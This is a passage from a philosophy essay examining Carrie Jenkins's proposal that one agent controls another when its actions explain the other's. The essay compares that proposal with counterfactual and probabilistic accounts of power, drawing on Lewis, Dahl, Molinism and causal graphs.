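# Control as explanation: when one agent's actions explain another's

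## The question and the proposed answer

One agent can control what another does. Parents control toddlers, up to a point, and a blackmailer can control a banker. Philosophers care about this relation mostly because it bears on freedom and blame. If someone else controlled what a person did, perhaps the person did not do it freely, and perhaps someone else is to blame. It is harder to say what control consists of.

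A drill sergeant calls "halt" and a recruit halts; he calls "about turn" and she turns about. If he had called something else, she would have done something else. If someone listed his calls in one column and her movements in another, the columns would match, and they would match just as well if swapped. Yet he controls her, not the other way round. What makes him the controller?

The sergeant outranks the recruit and intends her to obey his call. Control doesn't require higher rank, since a blackmailer controls people without outranking them. It arguably doesn't require intention either, since a newborn who wakes its parents at three in the morning may control them without meaning to. Carrie Jenkins (2006), in *I Wanna Have Control*, a blog post of 27 January, proposed a more general account, on which the agent in control is the one whose actions explain the other's. The recruit halts because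 the sergeant called "halt", not the other way round. This is the explanatory account of control. The agent in control is the controller, and the other agent is, in Jenkins's word, the controllee.

### Agents, bodies and things

The explanatory account is about one agent's control of another, not a person's control of a car or of their own legs. Unlike a car, the recruit has reasons for what she does. She heard the order, and she would rather not do press-ups. When the sergeant controls her, her halting is still something she does, so this kind of control raises questions about freedom that controlling a car does not.

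Control inside a single agent is also different. In an AI Alignment Forum post about what determines the direction in which a mind pushes the world, tsvibt (2022) gives the example of a desire for ice cream that controls where someone is walking, where the controller is part of the person. The post also describes a general who gives orders to a commander, who gives orders to privates. This is much closer to what Jenkins has in mind, since each of them is a separate agent who decides what to do.

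tsvibt also separates requests from one common kind of control, "cybernetic control", in which one party sets the standards that a mostly weaker party works by. Asking a free person for something does not count, because the person can refuse and because the one who asks is not the superior. Jenkins draws no line of this kind. Her test is whether one agent's actions explain the other's, whatever form those actions take.

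### A talk at St Andrews

The proposal came out of the philosophy of religion. Dean Zimmerman, a metaphysician at Rutgers University, had visited Arché, a philosophical research centre at the University of St Andrews, and given a talk on Molinism. Molinists hold that God knows what any person would freely do in any situation, including situations that never come about. For example, they hold that God knows whether Eve would have sinned if a toad had tempted her (Climenhaga and Rubio 2021). Bergmann (2024), in *Modest Molinism*, counts the view among the most popular ways of combining human freedom with God's full control over history.

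Zimmerman objects that Molinism might give God so much control that human beings would not count as free, as Rubio (2024) reports in *Still Another Anti-Molinist Argument*. Zimmerman read a paper called "Yet Another Anti-Molinist Argument" at Yale, apparently in April 2005, and at Oxford in November 2006, and published it in 2009. These dates come from his *Curriculum Vitae*, which does not list his talk at Arché, so it is only a fair guess that he presented the same material there.

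Whether God controls people by knowing what they would do depends partly on what control is, and that can be discussed without mentioning God. Jenkins writes that her point "came up" after the talk. She leaves God out and states it for any two agents, "you" and "they", and any actions, labeled F and G.

### What would have happened

"Had he called something else, she would have done something else" is a counterfactual, a statement of what would happen if some condition held, typically one that doesn't. In this case, the sergeant did call "halt". An everyday example is "if you had phoned, I would have waited", which may well be true even though you didn't phone and I didn't wait.

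One thing can depend on another in this counterfactual way, and Laurier (2007), in *Essential Dependence and Realism*, sets out the idea in two halves. P depends counterfactually on Q if and only if:

- P would not be the case if Q were not the case, and
- P would be the case if Q were the case.

On the parade ground, P is the recruit's halting and Q is the sergeant's call. She would not have halted without the call, and she would have halted with it. Following the philosopher David Lewis, Laurier adds that the second condition is trivially true when P and Q have both happened, so the only open question is whether she would have halted without the call.

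Jenkins opens her post by rejecting the counterfactual account of control, which says that X controls Y if Y would have acted differently had X acted differently. She considers this insufficient because counterfactual dependence can run in both directions at once, while control cannot.

If control cannot run in both directions, it is an asymmetric relation. A relation R is asymmetric if, whenever x stands in R to y, y does not stand in R to x. "Is the mother of" is asymmetric, because if Ann is Beth's mother, Beth is not Ann's mother. "Is a sibling of" is symmetric, because it holds in both directions whenever it holds at all. "Loves" is neither symmetric nor asymmetric, because the other person sometimes loves back and sometimes does not. Such relations are called non-symmetric.

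Some disputes depend entirely on whether a relation is asymmetric or merely non-symmetric. Most metaphysicians think that when one thing depends on another for its existence, the dependence is asymmetric. Barnes (2018), in *Symmetric Dependence*, argues that it is only non-symmetric, so that two things could sometimes depend on each other. Jenkins classes control with motherhood, as an asymmetric relation, so two agents cannot each be controlling the actions of the other.

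An asymmetric relation also never holds between a thing and itself. If x controls y, then y does not control x. So if x and y were the same person, that person would both control and not control themselves, which is impossible. Self-control is therefore not Jenkins's relation holding between a person and themselves.

### Answering "why did she do that?"

"Explain" has many uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* mentions explaining the meaning of a word, explaining how to bake a pie, and explaining a decision in the sense of justifying it. Philosophical theories of explanation mostly deal instead with why things happen. For example, the police explain a traffic accident in this sense when they report that the driver had been drinking and the road was icy. Similarly, whatever correctly answers the question "why did she do that?" explains her action.

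An accurate account of something may still fail to explain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a field guide to birds, which can describe the look of a species perfectly without explaining why the species looks or behaves as it does. Similarly, the two columns from the parade ground could be complete and free of error and still only describe who did what.

When Jenkins writes that one agent's actions explain another's, she means a relation between the actions themselves, not an account that someone gives. The relation holds whether or not anyone asks about it. Both what explains and what is explained must be real. Climenhaga and Rubio allow that they might be facts, events or substances, but require that they be true, have occurred or exist, so an order that the sergeant never gave cannot explain anything.

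A single action can also have several correct explanations. The recruit halted because she wanted to stay out of trouble and knew that halting was the way to do it, and because the sergeant called "halt". These explanations are compatible, since his call made halting the way to stay out of trouble. So the explanatory account allows that the controllee has her own reasons. It requires only that the controller's action be among the things that explain hers, or perhaps that it be the main one. Jenkins does not say how much of the explanation the controller's action must supply.

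She also does not say that explaining an action is the same as causing it. Philosophers disagree about whether all explanations cite causes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One of the post's first commenters asked why she had not simply written "cause".

### The explanatory account

Her central sentence reads: "You are in control just in case your actions explain the other guy's." Among philosophers "just in case" means "if and only if", so the sentence makes two claims at once:

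- If X's actions explain Y's, then X controls Y.
- If X controls Y, then X's actions explain Y's.

The first claim is that explanation is sufficient for control, and the second is that it is necessary. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other.

Jenkins is tentative, writing that "probably explanation" is needed. The sentence just before the central one can also be read as a weaker claim: "What matters is whose actions explain those of the other." That could mean only that, where two agents' actions already vary together, explanation determines which agent is in control. It would then imply nothing about agents whose actions do not vary together. But her replies to commenters fit the stronger reading better. She expects all cases of control to share the explanatory asymmetry, which is the second claim. When a commenter objects that Y's actions can depend on X's without X controlling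 Y, she resists his example and asks for another, which suggests that she wants to keep the first claim.

It makes sense to apply the account to one action at a time, since Jenkins speaks of control over someone's actions rather than over the person. The sergeant's calls explain why the recruit halts and turns, but not what she writes to her sister in the evening, which he does not control.

Intention is not part of the account either. The same commenter suggested adding that the controller must intend to bring about what the controllee does. Jenkins replied that this might give a sufficient condition for control but not a necessary one. She thinks control can be unintentional, so the newborn can stay on the list.

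She claims two merits for the account. One is that explanation has a direction, the same direction as control. "She halted because he called" is true and "he called because she halted" is false, even though the calls and halts always occur together. If explanation is asymmetric, an account of control based on it needs no separate assumption to make control asymmetric.

The other merit is that explanatory dependence offers a natural way to understand the sense that the recruit's actions depend on the sergeant's, beyond the two merely varying together. She acts as she does because he acts as he does. A commenter suggested saying instead that the controllee acts "in virtue of" the controller or the controller's will. Jenkins liked the phrase but suspected that it sounded right only because people can use it to indicate explanatory dependence, in which case it would be another way of stating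 the same idea.

### A post and eight comments

The whole account consists of a post of four short paragraphs and eight comments, three of them by Jenkins. In the first comment, a reader named Andrew asked why the explanatory relation holds between some things and not others, and how anyone could know when it does. Jenkins answered that she did not know at the moment, and that she would probably try to work it out if she were going to write a paper on the topic. She added that she had far too much else to do, and no paper on control followed.

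Jenkins did keep working on the two notions the account relies on, explanation and dependence. *Romeo, René, and the Reasons Why* (2008) is about what explanation is, and *Is Metaphysical Dependence Irreflexive?* (2011) is about whether a thing can depend on itself. She was already interested in dependence before the January 2006 post. Laurier discusses a 2005 article in which she argued that counterfactual dependence is too weak to capture what realists and their opponents disagree about when they ask whether some fact depends on the mind. She thought a stronger kind was needed, on which the mind's having some feature is part of what it is for the fact to obtain.

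tsvibt, working on a different problem and without mentioning Jenkins, also links control to explanation. tsvibt admits to having no definition of control but describes it as whatever lies behind the explanations people give when they answer questions such as "What's controlling X?". This is close to the explanatory account, but tsvibt treats explanations as a way of finding control. Jenkins, by contrast, told her commenters that she doubted whether cases of control had anything deeper in common than the explanatory asymmetry itself.

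## Why matching actions are not enough for control

Jenkins rejects the counterfactual account in a few sentences. Set out in steps, her argument is:

1. If the counterfactual account is right, any two agents who would each do F if the other did control each other.
2. Control is asymmetric, so no two agents control each other.
3. So if there could be two agents who would each do F if the other did, the counterfactual account is wrong.

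In *I Wanna Have Control*, Jenkins describes a case where, necessarily, one agent does F if and only if the other does. Suppose Ann and Ben match in this way, and F is raising a hand. There is no possible situation in which only one of them raises a hand. So if Ann raised her hand, Ben would raise his, and if Ben raised his, Ann would raise hers. The counterfactual account implies that Ann controls Ben and that Ben controls Ann. Jenkins thinks this is impossible, and concludes that such counterfactuals are not sufficient for control. They might still be necessary for it.

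### Who holds the counterfactual account?

Several well-known accounts of power and control come close to the view Jenkins rejects. Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, wrote that if someone controls an outcome, the outcome must depend counterfactually on what they do, and what they do must depend on which outcome they want. He did not say that counterfactual dependence is enough for control. *Power and luck* (2012) reports that the political philosopher Brian Barry called power "an inherently counterfactual notion", the ability to change outcomes from what they would otherwise have been in the direction one desires. If things would have gone someone's way anyway, Barry calls it luck. Because his account also includes the agent's desires, he does not say that counterfactual dependence is enough either.

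Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, a classic article in political science, comes closer, because it offers a way of measuring power. A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. If w is what A does and x is how B responds, the amount of A's power is

M = P(x | w) − P(x | not w),

which is the probability of the response given A's action, minus its probability without that action. In Dahl's example, a student called Jones has one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. If his professor threatens to fail him unless he reads it, the chance rises to 99 in a hundred. The professor's power over Jones's holiday reading is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98.

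The same calculation in the other direction leads to something very like Jenkins's problem. Suppose the professor threatens a random half of a large class. About 99% of the students who read the book will have received the threat, as will about 1% of those who did not read it. So the students' power over the professor's threats also comes out at 0.98. The two figures are not always equal, but they always have the same sign. If threats make reading more probable, reading makes it more probable that there was a threat. A measure that uses only these probabilities will therefore count the students as controllers whenever it counts the professor as one.

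Dahl avoids this by also requiring that A's action come before B's response and that A and B have some connection, though he leaves "connection" undefined.

### Counterfactuals that run one way

Counterfactuals may do better than probabilities here. Suppose the recruit had turned about instead of halting. We could say that the sergeant would still have called "halt" and that she would have been punished for disobeying. This is at least as natural as inferring, from the fact that his calls and her movements always match, that he would have called "about turn".

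Someone who answers yes is reasoning from a change in an effect back to a change in its cause, which Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, calls back-tracking. In his example, Jim and Jack quarreled yesterday and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask for help after a quarrel, so if he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis grants that this reasoning can be right in a special context. On what he calls the standard reading, though, the quarrel still happened, Jim somehow overcomes his pride, and Jack refuses.

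His theory of counterfactuals uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be. "If A were the case, C would be the case" is true, roughly, when C holds in the worlds most similar to ours in which A holds. For the standard reading, Lewis judges similarity by four rules, in order of importance:

- Avoid big, widespread violations of the laws of nature.
- Keep as large a region of space and time as possible exactly as it is in our world.
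- Avoid even small violations of the laws.
- Give little or no weight to things being only approximately as they are in our world.

A world in which the recruit turns about could match ours exactly until just before she moves, when a few neurons in her brain misfire, in violation of the laws of nature. By then the sergeant has already called "halt". Alternatively, the world could depart from ours earlier, so that he calls "about turn" and she obeys. Both worlds need a small violation of the laws, but the one with the misfiring neurons matches ours for longer, so it is more similar to ours. Therefore, if she had turned about, he would still have called "halt". Her movement still depends on his order, because if he had called "about turn", she would have obeyed as usual.

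Lewis's rules don't favor the past over the future. Rennick and McDonnell (2025) point out in *Backwards counterfactuals* that "hold the past fixed" is a rule of thumb that usually gives the right results, not the rule Lewis wrote. He gets the asymmetry from a fact about worlds like ours. A tiny violation of the laws of nature is enough to make a world depart from ours, but making it exactly like ours again would take a huge one. If President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button and the signal had then vanished, his fingerprint, the click on a tape and the light leaving the window would still have remained. Every trace would have to disappear for the two worlds to match again.

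On the standard reading, actions often match without either depending counterfactually on the other. When two recruits halt on an order, each would have heard the order and halted even if the other had marched on. March (1955), in *An Introduction to the Theory and Measurement of Influence*, similarly notes that although the behavior of the premiers of Hungary and Romania seems to vary together, this does not establish that either influences the other. Dahl describes a "chameleon", a senator who always guesses how the majority will vote and votes with it. Judged by his voting record, he would rank among the most powerful senators, but changing his vote would have changed the result only when the Senate was split by a single vote.

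This is a serious reply to Jenkins. Her argument needs two agents who would each do F if the other did, and ordinary cases of one-way control include no such pair. The sergeant's calls and the recruit's movements match perfectly, but the movements depend counterfactually on the calls and not the other way round. So a defender of the counterfactual account can say that the counterfactuals give control its direction, without appealing to explanation.

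How well the reply works depends partly on how firmly one rules out back-tracking. Lewis allows exceptions for time travel and perhaps for the immediate past. Bennett (1984), in *Counterfactuals and temporal direction*, offers a rival analysis on which forward and backward counterfactuals can be true together. Elga, in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, argues that Lewis's analysis fails to produce the asymmetry in many ordinary cases. But the counterfactual account needs only the asymmetry, not Lewis's derivation of it, so a defender could accept Elga's objection and still think that the sergeant would have called "halt" regardless.

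Lewis's barometer example, from his earlier paper, should also interest Jenkins. A barometer's reading depends on the air pressure, but Lewis denies that if the reading had been higher, the pressure would have been higher. He finds it easier to accept that if the reading had been higher, it would have been *because* the pressure was higher. Similarly, "if she had turned about, it would have been because he told her to" sounds fine. Adding "because" makes the back-tracking sentence acceptable, perhaps by making clear which action explains the other.

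### A match that nothing could break

Ann and Ben, by contrast, match necessarily. Lewis counts "if A were the case, C would be the case" as true if some world with both A and C is closer to ours than any world with A but without C. In Jenkins's case, there are worlds in which both Ann and Ben raise their hands, but none in which only Ann does. "If Ann raised her hand, Ben would raise his" is therefore true however one measures similarity, and so is the counterfactual from Ben to Ann. Both hold whether Lewis, Bennett or Elga is right about the past.

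For this to work, "necessarily" has to mean more than "by a law of nature". If Ann's and Ben's hands went up together only because of a law, then in some possible worlds a small violation of that law would let Ann raise her hand while Ben's stayed down. Lewis is willing to use such worlds because he thinks the laws are weighty but "not sacred".

It is easy to find examples of two agents matching in this stronger way. Necessarily, Ann marries Ben if and only if Ben marries Ann, and Ann sells Ben her car if and only if he buys it from her. But Ann's marrying Ben and Ben's marrying Ann look like one event with two descriptions, and a defender of the counterfactual account could reasonably require the two actions to be distinct. Lewis has a similar requirement for causal dependence. He holds that no event depends causally on itself, or on another event that overlaps with it, even when the appropriate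 counterfactuals are true. Whether distinct events ever have absolutely necessary connections is controversial, and philosophers who follow David Hume deny that they do.

A more promising example comes from theology. Suppose that God necessarily exists, that nothing can happen unless God wills it, and that whatever God wills must happen. Then, necessarily, Eve sins if and only if God wills that she does. God's willing and Eve's sinning are distinct, but if either had been different, the other would have been too. Someone might reasonably worry that God controls Eve, but the counterfactual account implies that Eve controls God, which nobody would worry about.

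One could object that such a God is impossible, so the example refutes nothing. That position is consistent, but it would be odd if the claim that Eve controls God were wrong only because no such God could exist.

### Can knowledge or timing break the tie?

One could keep the counterfactual account and add a condition that picks out the controller when the counterfactuals hold in both directions. Jenkins, for example, considers the suggestion that if exactly one of the two agents is aware of the counterfactual relationship between their actions, that agent may be the controller.

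The proposal fits some cases well. Baldwin's *Power and Social Exchange* describes someone who secretly controls the temperature in another person's room and so gets them to take off their sweater. Only the person controlling the temperature knows what is going on.

But Jenkins replies that someone can be aware that another person is controlling her actions without that person being aware of it. A newborn who wakes its parents at night is such a case, if it controls them at all. Only the parents know that they get up because it cries, so the awareness proposal would make them the controllers.

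Dahl imagines asking his son to stay home on Saturday morning and mow the lawn. The request inevitably causes the son to go swimming, when he would otherwise have stayed home. Dahl calls this "negative power" and admits that people do not ordinarily think of it as power. But suppose it is a form of control, and that the son has noticed the pattern while his father has not. Then only the son is aware of the relationship, even though his father's request still causes him to go swimming.

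The proposal has another problem, which Jenkins doesn't mention. Often both agents know about the match. The sergeant and the recruit both know that she does what he calls. The proposal identifies who is in control only when exactly one agent is aware of the match, so it doesn't identify who is in control here, even though this is about as clear a case of control as there is.

Timing could break the tie. Dahl requires the controller to act before the controllee, which gives the right result for the sergeant, who calls before the recruit moves. But Lewis rejects the corresponding rule for causation, that causes must come before their effects, for two reasons. When one thing causes two others in succession, the earlier of them comes before the later without causing it. The rule also excludes simultaneous and backward causation by definition. Both points apply to control. A person who predicts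 what someone else will do, and acts on the prediction, may act first without controlling anyone. And if God is outside time, as many theists believe, God's willing does not come before Eve's sinning, so Dahl's requirement would exclude God's control of Eve by definition.

### When two people control each other

In the post, Jenkins states that control is asymmetric without arguing for it. The premise needs support, because there seem to be plenty of counterexamples. Two people in a bad marriage may each control the other, and so may two business partners who each own half of the shares.

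Social scientists argued about this long before 2006, mostly using the words "power" and "influence". Dahl and Baldwin treat these as interchangeable with "control", although two people can probably influence each other more easily than they can control each other. Baldwin reports that March and Herbert Simon held that if A has power over B, then B does not have power over A. Baldwin thinks this confuses people with events. If one event causes another, the second does not cause the first. But people do many different things, so A can influence B in one respect while B influences A in another. In his example, A can get B to play the piano, and B can get A to rake the yard.

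The case of the piano and the yard is consistent with asymmetry once the actions are specified. A controls whether B plays, B does not control whether A gets B to play, and the raking is a separate matter. Taking turns is also consistent with asymmetry. The sociologist Dennis Wrong, whom Baldwin discusses, observed that people continually swap the roles of power holder and power subject. Control can be one-way in each exchange even if it is not one-way in the relationship as a whole.

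Threats are harder, because they can work in both directions at once. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each threatened to launch nuclear missiles if the other did. If both threats were sincere, two counterfactuals were true: the Americans would have launched if the Soviets had, and the Soviets would have launched if the Americans had. Neither involves back-tracking, since each describes a launch and then a response to it. So the counterfactual account implies that each side controlled the other. This is not absurd. Baldwin says that social scientists would normally describe nuclear deterrence as two separate and fairly successful attempts at influence.

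This challenges Jenkins's argument. In an everyday case where the counterfactuals do hold in both directions, one may be tempted to keep the counterfactual account and give up asymmetry.

She can respond by specifying times as well as actions. If either the Soviets or the Americans hold their fire at noon, that helps to explain why the other side holds its fire at ten past. These are four different actions, two by each side, and no two of them explain each other. So the two superpowers can control each other even though control between any pair of actions runs only one way.

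Haggling works similarly, up to a point. The buyer offers $4,000, which leads the seller to come down to $5,000, which leads the buyer to go up to $4,500. But the final price is a single outcome that depends on both of them, and Baldwin treats the buyer and seller as sharing power over it. Specifying times and respects doesn't divide up that outcome. Still, the price isn't an action by either of them, and two people can share control of a price without controlling each other.

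Dancers are the most difficult case. Suppose Ann and Ben hold hands, lean back and spin. Each can lean that way only because the other is leaning, so each depends on the other in the same respect and at the same time. Dividing the time more finely may not remove this mutual dependence. A pull takes a moment to travel along an arm, so Ann's posture now depends on what Ben did a fraction of a second ago, but it is doubtful that anyone performs an action in a hundredth of a second. If control is a relation between agents' actions, the relevant action seems to be the whole lean, and over the whole lean the dependence is mutual.

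Jenkins could say that Ann and Ben depend on each other here without either controlling the other, since neither is making the other do anything. That seems plausible for dancers who have both chosen to spin, but less clear for two people who are each trying to pull the other off balance.

### The claim the argument needs

Jenkins needs only the claim that control can run one way while the counterfactuals run both ways, rather than the stronger claim that control is asymmetric. The counterfactual account is meant to hold in every case, so it would fail if there were even one possible case in which Y would have acted differently had X done so, but X does not control Y.

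Jenkins needs a case in which control runs one way while the counterfactuals run both ways. The claim that there are such cases is compatible with mutual control between dancers, spouses or superpowers, but it is a little stronger than the claim that control is non-symmetric, as love is. Control might sometimes run one way, and counterfactuals sometimes both ways, but never in the same case. A defender of Lewis's standard reading might say that whenever control runs one way, so do the counterfactuals. Jenkins could answer with a case like that of the God whose will Eve's actions necessarily match. Her own description of two agents who necessarily both do F, or both don't, is not enough, because it doesn't specify which of them is in control, or whether either is.

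Giving up strict asymmetry may also make the explanatory account easier to defend. Khalifa, Millson and Risjord (2018), in *Inference, Explanation, and Asymmetry*, describe explanation as asymmetric "give or take some rare exceptions". If control were always asymmetric, any two actions that explained each other would be a counterexample to Jenkins's account, but they need not be if control can occasionally be mutual.

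## Dependence and the direction of explanation

The recruit's movements and the sergeant's calls vary together, but her movements depend on his calls and not the other way around. In *I Wanna Have Control*, Jenkins claims that explanation makes sense of this difference, though she doesn't say how. Philosophers of science have argued about the same difference for decades, usually with the example of a flagpole and its shadow.

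### The flagpole and its shadow

A flagpole 10 meters tall stands on flat ground. If h is its height, s the length of its shadow and a the angle of the sun above the horizon, then

s = h / tan(a).

When the sun is at 45°, tan(a) is 1 and the 10-meter flagpole casts a 10-meter shadow. Rearranging the equation gives h = s × tan(a), so the flagpole's height can also be calculated from the shadow's length and the sun's angle. The two calculations are equally good, but the shadow is 10 meters long because the flagpole is 10 meters tall, and it would be odd to say that the flagpole is 10 meters tall because of its shadow.

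*Metaphysical Explanatory Asymmetries* (Wieland and Weber, 2010) compares several attempts to say where this direction comes from. The flagpole example was awkward for Carl Hempel, who held that explaining a fact means deducing it from a law together with particular conditions. Both calculations are deductions of that kind, so the shadow's length would explain the flagpole's height. Hempel accepted this because he thought that understanding why something is so amounts to seeing that it was to be expected, and someone who has measured the shadow should expect a 10-meter flagpole. Most philosophers of science were unconvinced. Jenkins could not use Hempel's notion of explanation, since anyone who sees the recruit halt should expect that the sergeant called "halt". Her halting would then explain his call, and the explanatory account would imply that she controls him too.

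Daniel Hausman adds that a deduction explains its conclusion only if someone could change any one of its starting conditions without also changing the others. Suppose someone uses mirrors to make the sunlight arrive at 20° instead of 45°. The flagpole is still 10 meters tall, and the first formula correctly predicts a shadow of about 27.5 meters. But the second formula starts from the shadow and the angle, and changing the angle changes the shadow. Someone who used the old shadow length would conclude that the flagpole was now 3.6 meters tall.

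Philip Kitcher's answer compares the cases each explanation can cover, without changing anything. If shadows explained flagpoles' heights by day, something else would have to explain them at night, whereas a single kind of explanation could cover every flagpole at every hour. Wieland and Weber suggest that this explanation would describe what height the customer ordered and how the factory made sure of delivering it. Similarly, on the parade ground, the sergeant still calls "halt" to the others when the recruit is off sick. There is no reason to think that whatever explains his call then doesn't also explain it on the days when she is there.

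### Dependence and possibility

In her 2005 article on whether facts depend on minds, Jenkins argued that dependence is not just a matter of what is possible or necessary. She thought modal dependence was too weak. As Laurier defines it, P depends modally on Q if and only if, necessarily, P is the case only if Q is.

One of her examples is someone who thinks that mathematics is a human construction. This person might agree that 2 + 2 = 4 is true in every possible world, including worlds without people, so its truth does not depend modally on us. But they still think that what it is for 2 + 2 to equal 4 is for us to construct certain mathematical structures, and that seems to be a way of thinking that arithmetic depends on us. Laurier replies that Jenkins has quietly changed what she means by dependence. If our construction of these structures were literally part of what it is for 2 + 2 to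 equal 4, then 2 + 2 could not equal 4 without it.

A less controversial argument comes from Kit Fine, whose work inspired hers. Socrates and the set whose only member is Socrates exist in exactly the same possible worlds, yet the set depends on Socrates and not vice versa. Barnes adds that if numbers exist necessarily, nothing could exist without them, but it shouldn't follow that everything depends on numbers.

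Necessity is also a poor guide to exactly what something depends on. If the sergeant calls "halt", then necessarily he either calls "halt" or sneezes. But the recruit halts because the sergeant called "halt", not because the sergeant either called "halt" or sneezed.

This supports Jenkins's case against the counterfactual account. If Ann and Ben raise their hands in exactly the same possible worlds, they are like Socrates and the set containing only him, and no further information about possible worlds will determine which of them is in control.

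Control needs explanatory dependence, as when a recruit halts because someone orders her to. It does not need the stronger relation that Jenkins proposed in 2005, in which one fact is part of what it is for another to obtain. An order is not part of what it is for the recruit to halt, since she also halts at the edge of a busy road without one.

### A graph of what explains what

Climenhaga and Rubio (2021), in *Molinism*, represent explanation with a directed acyclic graph, a kind of diagram that other researchers use for causes. Each node stands for a fact, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first fact directly influences whether the second holds. The arrows never form a loop.

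Suppose a colonel nods, so the sergeant calls "halt", so a recruit halts, so the recruit behind walks into her. An arrow runs from each of these facts to the next. Another runs from the first recruit's training to her halt, because without it she would not know what to do. The call and the training are the halt's parents. A node's ancestors are its parents, their parents, and so on, so the nod is an ancestor of the halt and of the collision. One fact is explanatorily prior to another if and only if it is one of the other's ancestors.

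Explanatory priority is weaker than explanation. In an example from Climenhaga and Rubio, Sally smokes and does not get lung cancer. Her smoking is prior to her not getting cancer because it influences whether she gets it, but it does nothing to explain why she doesn't.

The distinction between priority and explanation matters for control. Suppose a father begs his daughter not to join the army, and she joins anyway for reasons of her own. His plea influenced whether she would join, and so is prior to her joining, but it doesn't explain why she joined. If priority were enough for control, he would have controlled her joining. Jenkins can say that he didn't, because she holds that control requires explanation.

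A full explanation settles that something happens. Climenhaga and Rubio hold that a set of facts fully explains another fact if:

- every fact in the set is prior to it,
- nothing prior to the facts in the set influences it except by way of the set, and
- the set entails it.

Suppose the call and the training together guarantee that the recruit halts. Then they fully explain her halting, although neither does so alone. If the nod guarantees the call, then the nod and the training also fully explain it. The two explanations don't compete, because the second describes an earlier stage of the same process.

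Climenhaga and Rubio need full explanations to argue that Molinism leaves no room for human freedom. Ordinary control requires less. The sergeant's call doesn't by itself guarantee that the recruit halts, because an untrained recruit might have kept walking. So the explanatory account should require only that the controller's action partly explain the controllee's. It then seems to follow that the colonel also controls the recruit, but this is acceptable because controlling recruits is roughly a colonel's role.

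Sometimes there are two independent full explanations, as when two executioners each fire a fatal shot. Suppose the sergeant and a corporal both call "halt" at the same moment. Given the soldier's training, either call would have been enough. She would still have halted if the sergeant had kept quiet, but his call seems to be part of why she halted. If so, explanatory dependence can hold even when she would have halted without him.

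### Three graphs for one match

Researchers who study causation often assume that if one event makes another more probable, then the first explains the second, the second explains the first, or something else explains both. Climenhaga and Rubio accept this assumption, but Elliott Sober disputes it, citing sea levels in Venice and bread prices in Britain, which have both risen over the centuries for unrelated reasons. Still, the assumption is a sensible starting point when two people keep doing the same thing.

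Wieland and Weber describe two students who hand in nearly identical exams. Perhaps the first copied from the second, or the second from the first, or a third person gave both of them the answers. Whom to punish depends on which of these happened.

To make the numbers easy, suppose the exam consists of yes-or-no questions. Students X and Y always give the same answer, and each answers "yes" with probability 0.5. Three simple graphs fit:

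- X → Y: X tosses a coin for each answer, and Y copies X.
- Y → X: Y tosses the coin, and X copies Y.
- X ← Z → Y: Z tosses the coin, and X and Y both copy Z.

The examiner can't tell these three cases apart by reading the answers, because in each one X has written "yes" exactly when Y has. An intervention would tell them apart. It sets one variable from outside without changing what normally influences it. For example, the examiner could make X write "yes" regardless of any coin or neighbor's paper.

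An intervention on a variable affects only that variable and its descendants in the graph, a rule that Dehghani, Iliev and Kaufmann discuss in *Causal Explanation and Fact Mutability in Counterfactual Reasoning*. If the examiner makes X write "yes" and Y copies X, Y will write "yes" with probability 1. If X normally copies Y, Y's coin is unaffected and Y writes "yes" with probability 0.5. If both normally copy Z, the probability is again 0.5, because Z's coin is unaffected and Y still copies Z. The examiner can distinguish the last two cases by making Y write "yes" and looking at X.

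| Graph | Chance that Y writes "yes", having seen X write it | Chance that Y writes "yes", having made X write it | Chance that X writes "yes", having made Y write it |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Y → X | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| X ← Z → Y | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The numbers in the first column are all the same, and "varies with" captures only those numbers. "Depends on" makes a difference to the other two columns.

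Using interventions also corrects Dahl's measure of power, which is the difference that an action makes to the probability of a response. The probabilities that the examiner gets by reading the answers give X and Y a power of 1 − 0 = 1 over each other, whichever graph is correct. The probabilities under intervention still give X a power of 1 over Y when Y copies X, but a power of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 in the other two graphs.

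Dehghani and colleagues point out that interventions can't account for back-tracking counterfactuals, because intervening on an effect leaves its causes unchanged. So "if she had turned about, he would have called 'about turn'" would be true only if he had in fact called "about turn". This limitation helps in working out who controls whom, since back-tracking made the recruit look like a controller.

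Interventions cannot separate two things that match necessarily, which matters for Jenkins's original case. When X normally copies Y, making X write "yes" produces a mismatch half the time. But if Ann and Ben match necessarily, nobody could change what Ann writes without changing what Ben writes. Nor could anybody remove Socrates' set without removing Socrates. If dependence has a direction in such cases, interventions do not give it one. Someone who thinks that dependence consists entirely in what interventions would change has to say that when God necessarily wills whatever Eve does, neither depends on the other. Jenkins never defines explanation by interventions, so she can say that Eve sins because God wills it and not the reverse.

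### Why explanations don't go in circles

Climenhaga and Rubio define explanatory priority by the paths of arrows in their graphs, which makes it transitive and asymmetric. It is transitive because a path from the nod to the call and another from the call to the halt together make a path from the nod to the halt. It is asymmetric because if two facts were each prior to the other, the paths between them would make a loop, and the graphs have no loops.

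A further argument is needed to show that explanation in the world fits graphs without loops, and Climenhaga and Rubio base theirs on what people already believe about influence. Suppose a friend bets a dollar that no two of eight randomly chosen people were born on the same day of the week. There are only seven days in a week, so he loses and pays. The arithmetic influences whether he loses, and his losing influences whether he pays, so it seems that the arithmetic influences whether he pays. Influence passes along the chain even though one link is mathematical and the other causal. But nothing influences whether it is itself the case. So if X influenced Y and Y influenced X, X would influence itself, which is impossible.

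William Lane Craig doubts that explanatory priority is transitive, and offers an apparent counterexample. John is going to a party because Mary is going, and Mary is going because John is going. If explanatory priority were transitive, John would be going because John is going, which is plainly wrong. Climenhaga and Rubio deny that the case is possible as Craig describes it. Instead, John could go because Mary signaled that she would go if he did, and Mary could go because John signaled the same to her. Each person's signal then explains why the other goes, and neither person's going explains the other's, so there is no loop.

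If signaling is enough for control, John and Mary control each other as the two superpowers did: each controls the other through one action and is controlled in another. The explanatory account can allow this and still treat explanation as asymmetric.

The spinning dancers are harder to fit in. A graph without loops would need arrows from Ann's posture at one moment to Ben's at the next, and from Ben's to Ann's at the moment after that. It could describe very well how they hold each other up, but if these moments are too short for an action, it would not show one agent's action explaining another's.

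### Things that depend on themselves or each other

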